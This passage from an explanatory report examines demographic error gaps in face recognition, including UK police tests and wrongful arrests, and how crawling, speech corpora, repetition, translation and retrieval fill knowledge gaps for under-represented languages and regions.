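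Poor photography can also cause errors, especially false non-matches. In Grother and colleagues' study, Black people had the lowest false non-match rate in mugshots, which follow a photographic standard designed to work for both dark and light skin. But in lower-quality photographs from border crossings, false non-matches were generally more common among people born in Africa and the Caribbean. Sirotin (2021) reports tests of one recognition system with 11 camera systems. Two photographs of the same person got higher similarity scores when the face appeared lighter, and this lightness predicted the scores better than race did. The size of the effect depended on the camera.

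Bad lighting is a much weaker explanation for false matches, since the large differences between groups also appear in high-quality portraits.

The makeup of the gallery can matter as much as the algorithm. In results from NIST's guide, one algorithm made false matches about 200 times as often when searching for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as often for West African women. But the gallery contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women.

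If most false matches were between women from the same region, dividing each region's rate by the number of women from that region in the gallery roughly corrects for the gallery's makeup. The corrected rate is about 60 times the Eastern European one for East Asian women and 50 times for West African women. The tenfold difference between East Asian and West African women therefore came almost entirely from the gallery. The large differences from Eastern European women remain after the correction, so the algorithm must have been worse at telling apart women within each of the other two groups.

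### A British police algorithm

A British test avoided this problem by using a balanced gallery. UK police search about 19 million custody photographs around 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). They use software that Cognitec released in 2020 and has since updated several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

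The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tests the version that police use. The laboratory searched for 401 volunteers in a gallery of about 180,000 photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. The volunteers' photographs were generally clear. With no similarity threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

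The laboratory also ran 3,914 searches with the volunteers' own photographs removed from the gallery, so that any match was false. The table shows the share of these searches that returned at least one match, and the share of the first set of searches that returned the right person.

| Threshold | Right person returned | Any false match | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
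|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women were about 25 times as likely to give a false match as searches for Black men. Dark skin alone therefore can't explain the difference. A shortage of Black women in the training data could explain it, but companies rarely disclose what they train on.

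Higher scores for some groups also don't fully explain the results. They could explain the results for Asian people, who had more false matches than white people and also more correct ones (98% against 91% at the strictest threshold). But Black people had more false matches than white people and fewer correct ones (87%), so the software seems to have been worse at telling Black people's faces apart.

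Which groups are falsely matched most often depends partly on whom police search for. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top false candidates and white men 4%. When the laboratory adjusted the searches to match the make-up of people arrested in England and Wales, Black women made up 9% and white men 29%. Black women were still heavily over-represented, since they accounted for only about 1% of the arrests.

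Police could already reduce the bias by raising the threshold for a match. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. They reversed the decision the next month, after forces complained of fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

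In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of correct matches. The much larger drop in candidates from police searches suggests that many of the lost candidates were false matches, that correct matches score much lower with poor security footage, or both. The police documents do not show which explanation is right, and officials refused to tell the journalists what threshold was in use.

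The Home Office says a trained operator and an investigator check every possible match. It has bought a new algorithm that it says can run without significant differences between groups, and planned to begin operational tests in early 2026. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many people police questioned because of a false match.

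### How a match becomes an arrest

The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports over a dozen. Higher false match rates for Black people may well have contributed. But the cases are few, and the same pattern could arise if police search for Black suspects more often or if their photo galleries contain disproportionately many Black people.

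In the cases the Federation of American Scientists describes, police also made mistakes. They used a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face to identify Christopher Gatlin as a suspect in an assault, then steered the victim towards choosing him. Gatlin spent 17 months in jail. Robert Williams became a suspect in a theft because of a poor, shadowed image from a security video. Police had no eyewitness, so they asked an employee of the shop's insurance company, who had watched the video, to pick the thief from a set of photographs, and they did not check Williams's alibi.

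Asking a witness to confirm a match is a weak safeguard. A search returns whoever most resembles the suspect, perhaps from among millions of people, so even a wrong candidate is likely to look familiar. Under New York police rules, a match is only a lead, but after a false match, a victim picked Trevis Williams from a photo lineup. Police arrested him even though he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had first described.

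Officers who check matches may not catch the errors either. The Federation of American Scientists cites research showing that people miss many of the mistakes that face recognition systems make, partly because people and systems struggle with the same difficult pictures. People are also better at recognising faces of their own race. One proposed explanation is that they have seen more of them, which would be similar to the effect of unbalanced training data on a model.

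These mistakes can harm people of any race. In July 2025, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a white grandmother in Tennessee, for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She spent nearly six months in jail and lost her home, and is now suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

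US courts have begun to consider whether a face recognition match is enough for an arrest. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes a November ruling by a federal judge in Kentucky that the Constitution forbids arresting someone solely because of an uncorroborated AI conclusion. Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud, showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He alleges in his lawsuit that the police department's policy already forbade using face recognition alone to identify a suspect.

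## How much do better data fix, and what do they leave?

Training on balanced collections of face photographs reduces errors for under-represented groups but does not make error rates equal. Gaps in text and speech can be harder to fill, because people never wrote down or recorded much of what is missing. Developers can collect more data, repeat the scarce data they have, generate extra text, or let a model look up facts when it answers.

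### Collecting more

In December 2024, Common Crawl launched the Web Languages Project, which asks speakers of languages other than English to suggest websites. Common Crawl's crawler follows links from a list of known sites, called seeds, so it never reaches a site that no seed leads to. By September 2025, Vaughan reports, 67 people had helped add over 4,700 addresses. A single crawl typically has more than two billion pages, so the project will make a difference only if those addresses lead to many more. Some of the added pages will also not be labelled with the right language, because CLD2, the tool that assigns the labels, could not recognise seven of the 42 languages whose lists were waiting for a native speaker's review.

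Common Crawl's *Turning 30,000 Arabic Domains Into a Better Crawl* (2026) describes a larger donation, from the Qatar Computing Research Institute. Ten native speakers had each graded 3,000 Arabic sites. Common Crawl removed the poor ones and those no longer in Arabic, which left 18,200. The institute had found all the sites in older Common Crawl data, but fewer than half of those that passed the quality check appeared in the three latest crawls. Using them as seeds could therefore still add a lot of Arabic text. Neither post measures the effect on a model's errors.

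Speech projects have measured it. Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues (2025), in *Swivuriso*, recorded 3,000 hours of speech in seven South African languages, with local teams writing many of the prompts. They then fine-tuned a version of Whisper on the recordings and compared its word error rate before and after:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + inserted words) / words spoken

After fine-tuning, Whisper's word error rate fell from 223% to 13% for Setswana and from 190% to 12% for Xitsonga. Wrong and missing words can add at most 100 percentage points to the rate, so Whisper originally inserted at least 123 extra words for every 100 spoken in Setswana. After fine-tuning, it inserted at most 13. Marivate and colleagues link rates above 100% to hallucination. Some of the inserted words may have been fragments of real ones, but probably not all.

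*WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller improvement across 19 African languages. Its corpus has about 2,340 transcribed hours of people describing pictures in their own language. Fine-tuning on it lowered Whisper's average word error rate from 122.5% to 51.2%. *WaxalNet* (Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 31.5% on the same corpus with a newer model, compared with 52.3% for the best existing model that covered all 19 languages. Error rates still ranged from 11% for Luganda to 69% for Ikposo, and training on other languages could not replace recordings of the language itself.

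Adding more hours of training speech helps less and less. In *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025), Whisper's error rate for Luganda fell from 99% with one hour to 20% with 200 hours, but for Ewe it was still above 30% with 100 hours. The kind of speech matters too. Marivate and colleagues trained one model on Swivuriso, which includes spontaneous speech, and another on an older corpus of people reading sentences aloud. The model trained on Swivuriso had an error rate of 24% on Swivuriso and 29% on the older corpus. The model trained on the older corpus had an error rate of 14% on that corpus but 71% on Swivuriso.

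### What nobody can collect, or should

These recordings teach a model to recognise words, which is different from teaching it local facts. WAXAL's speakers described pictures, and Marivate and colleagues told theirs to avoid sharing personal information. If people pass on a village's history only by word of mouth, a crawler cannot collect it until someone records it. Most of what a crawler can collect about the 2 billion people who do not use the internet was written by others.

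Some communities may not want their knowledge collected. When Common Crawl announced the Web Languages Project, it said that languages and the content written in them ultimately belong to their communities. An ordinary open licence gives a community little control, since anyone can reuse the data, including for profit. Marivate and colleagues chose such a licence for Swivuriso and added a statement against uses such as voice cloning, but they acknowledge that open licences often fail to protect Indigenous knowledge. They describe two alternatives: the Nwulite Obodo licence, which sets different terms for users in Africa and other developing countries than for users elsewhere, and the Esethu licence, whose revenue funds more data and local jobs. WAXAL's African partners led the collection and kept ownership of the data, though the corpus is public.

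Privacy is another reason not to fill some gaps in the training data. Badhe and colleagues point out that models are most likely to leak rare training examples word for word, and that repeating those examples raises the risk. If a model does not know a private person's birthday, it is better to teach it to decline the question than to add the birthday to its training data.

### Repeating scarce text

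Developers can also change how often a model encounters the data they already have. A common method for languages, called temperature sampling, gives a language with n tokens of text a share of training proportional to

n^(1/τ)

When τ (tau) is 1, each language has the same share of the training data as it has of the corpus. A higher τ makes the shares more equal. If a corpus has 99.9 billion tokens in one language and 0.1 billion in another, a ratio of 999 to 1, setting τ to 3.3 changes the ratio in training to about 8 to 1. In a run of 100 billion tokens, the smaller language then gets about 11 billion, so the model trains on the same text about 110 times.

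That is far too many. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared models trained on repeated text with models trained once on fresh text. They define the value of a repeated token as

(fresh tokens that would give the same result − unique tokens) / repeated tokens

A token in a second pass over the training data was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one. When a model with a billion parameters made four passes over a billion unique tokens, the repeated tokens were worth an average of 59% of fresh ones, so the three billion repeats were worth about 1.8 billion fresh tokens. The average fell to half after four or five passes in shorter training runs, and after about ten in the longest. Too many passes made the model worse at predicting new text, sometimes worse than after a single pass.

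Repeating the same texts stops helping because the model first learns patterns that also occur in other texts, but on later passes it increasingly learns the exact wording of the repeated ones. Chai and Xiong measured how well models predicted text from a mostly English corpus, not how often they made factual errors, so their numbers are only a rough guide to how much repetition would reduce hallucination in a language with little training text.

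Capping repetition avoids the worst of this. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) allowed at most six passes. Its model went through the Swedish text once, the Estonian text 4.5 times and the text in the scarcest languages six times. The best limit probably depends on the text's quality. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that carefully filtered German text kept helping well beyond four passes, and that a model trained on it outperformed one that kept receiving new but randomly chosen text.

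Reweighting the training data can considerably improve results for languages with little data. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which describes a speech recognition system for more than 1,600 languages, compares several data mixtures. Natural proportions gave by far the worst results for low-resource languages, and equal shares gave the best.

Temperature sampling, which oversamples scarce languages, may worsen a model's performance in other languages. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, trained language models on up to 400 languages, always with 40 billion tokens of English. With 400 languages, the average English test score was 50% with natural proportions and 42% with temperature sampling. They suggest that English suffered because related languages such as German and French got less training. They also warn that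 oversampling the scarcest languages amplifies noisy text. Some of that text is in the wrong language, because language detectors often mislabel small languages.

Repetition cannot supply a fact that the text lacks, and it did not dependably reduce hallucination in Miao and Kearns' experiments.

### Translated and generated text

For languages with little text online, machine translation can produce far more than already exists. *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) translated about 100 billion tokens of high-quality English web text into 36 languages. For Maltese, this gave 182 times as much text as the largest comparable collection of original web pages.

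Idahl and colleagues then trained models with about 2 billion parameters on either translated or original text. Across five languages, including Danish and Portuguese, the models trained on translations scored about 15% higher on standard tests, equivalent to a rise from 40 to 46. They caution that the English source text was also of higher quality, which could explain the whole gain. Many of the tests are also translated from English, which favours models trained on translations. All five languages have a fair amount of text, so the benefit for Maltese remains unproven.

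The models trained on original Norwegian did better at completing Norwegian idioms and answering quiz questions from the national broadcaster. This is to be expected, because a translated page contains only what its English author knew. Translation can therefore give a model general knowledge in Norwegian but little local knowledge of Norway.

A model trained on translations can also inherit the translator's faults. Idahl and colleagues trained models on text from three translation systems, and the models trained on better translations were rated more fluent. But the three models scored almost the same on standard Swedish tests, so a developer who relied on such tests would miss the difference. The ratings covered fluency rather than accuracy, but a mistranslated number, like the Greenlandic Wikipedia's figure for Canada's population, would presumably enter the training data in the same way.

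These faults can accumulate. According to *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026), much of the web text in lower-resource languages is already machine-translated. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that future translation systems may train on their corpus, so they label it as synthetic and recommend using it alongside original text.

Developers can also ask a stronger model to write new examples about rare subjects. But Badhe and colleagues warn that if models repeatedly train on other models' output, rare facts gradually disappear, a process called model collapse. If one document in 1,000 mentions a certain fact, and a model writes 1,000 new documents that mention it at the same rate, the chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. In that case, a model trained only on the new documents could not learn the fact. Keeping the original documents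 in the training data prevents this loss.

### Looking facts up

A model does not need to memorise a fact if it can look it up. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. The model then bases its answer on these passages. Developers can update the collection without retraining the model.

Errors mostly disappear when the right document is in the prompt, as in Hu and colleagues' test on pairs of scientists. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) found the same for local news, much of which is probably rare in training data. GPT-4o correctly judged 43% of statements from Africa without the relevant article and 98% with it.

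The study used 600 statements from six regions. Half were true and came from leading news outlets in each region, and half were false and came from the fact-checking service of the news agency AFP. Three models labeled each statement true, false or unclear, and "unclear" counted as wrong. They were given either the statement alone, the statement and tools for looking things up on Wikipedia, or the statement and the article it came from. The table gives their accuracy for the Global North (here North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region) and the Global South (Africa, Latin America and the Middle East).

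| Model | Region | Statement alone | With Wikipedia | With the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | North | 74.7% | 42.3% | 99.7% |
| GPT-4o | South | 55.3% | 23.3% | 97.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | North | 92.0% | 63.0% | 99.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | South | 77.7% | 34.0% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.3 | North | 89.0% | 88.3% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | South | 75.3% | 72.0% | 98.3% |

Overall, the study found that accuracy was 29.5% higher for the Global North, a relative difference averaged over the three models and three set-ups. The difference varied widely by set-up. Accuracy was on average 24% higher for the North with the statement alone, 63% higher with Wikipedia and only 1% higher with the article. The models could evidently understand news from the South when they had it, but they were much worse at finding it.

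Access to Wikipedia lowered accuracy mainly because GPT-4o and Claude answered "unclear" far more often. GPT-4o's unclear verdicts rose from 184 to 396, while its wrong verdicts (true statements called false, or false ones called true) fell from 26 to 7. Only GPT-4o became more reliable when it gave a definite verdict. The share of its definite verdicts that were wrong fell from 6.3% to 3.4%, while Claude's share stayed at 7.6% and Llama's barely changed, at about 17%.

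With Wikipedia, GPT-4o gave so few false verdicts that at least 74% of its verdicts on the South must have been "unclear". Its regional gap in that set-up came almost entirely from differences in what it could confirm, not in how often it stated a falsehood.

Some of the trouble came from the search tools, which could fetch a Wikipedia article only by its subject and a section only by its exact heading. To check a quotation attributed to Vladimir Putin, GPT-4o requested two sections that did not exist before it found one that did. The models date from 2024, and newer ones can search the whole web, which should narrow the gap. But every statement in the test came from a published article, so the test left out events that no news outlet had reported.

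### Why search inherits the web's gaps

A search can find a fact only if someone has published it, the index includes the page, and the software ranks the page high enough for the model to receive it. A training corpus also lacks facts that were never published or whose pages were never collected. For example, a village council's decision that no newspaper reported is missing from both the search index and the training corpus.

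The third can fail even when the page exists. Many systems use a dense retriever, a neural network that converts questions and passages into lists of numbers and selects the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. It learns to do this from examples, so it too can do badly on rare names. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) cites research in which dense retrievers did much worse than an older keyword method on simple questions about people, places and things, and worked mainly for those that were common in their training data. *RPDR* (2026) also says existing retrieval methods still struggle with long-tail questions.

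*With Argus Eyes* proposes estimating how likely the retriever is to miss each person or thing, then making those it is likely to miss easier to find in the index. This would help with pages that exist but rank too low, though it cannot help where there is no page.

### Choosing between remedies

New recordings and documents can add knowledge that no model has, but they are slow to produce. WAXAL took more than three years, and local experts transcribed only 10% to 17% of its audio. Repeating existing text takes much less work, but it leaves less training time for other languages. Translation adds text quickly, but that text brings an English perspective with it. For local facts, it may be best to publish new documents, with the community's consent, and let models search them, since a searchable page can be useful long before the next model is trained.

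Badhe and colleagues note that using search for every question can make answers worse when the model could already recall the fact without it. Some systems therefore search only when a question seems to concern something rare, which requires estimating how well the model can answer questions about the subject on its own.

Users need such an estimate too, and none of these remedies gives them one. An answer based on a single web page can read as smoothly as one based on thousands. According to Badhe and colleagues, models' confidence does not fall proportionally as facts become rarer, and people often accept fluent wrong answers in specialised fields. They suggest that developers document the limits of what their models cover.

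A refusal or an "unclear" verdict is more honest than an invented answer, but the user cannot tell from it whether the sources disagree, the search failed or hardly anyone has written about the subject. The risk scores in *With Argus Eyes* could help separate the last two cases, but they are meant for repairing the index, not for warning users.
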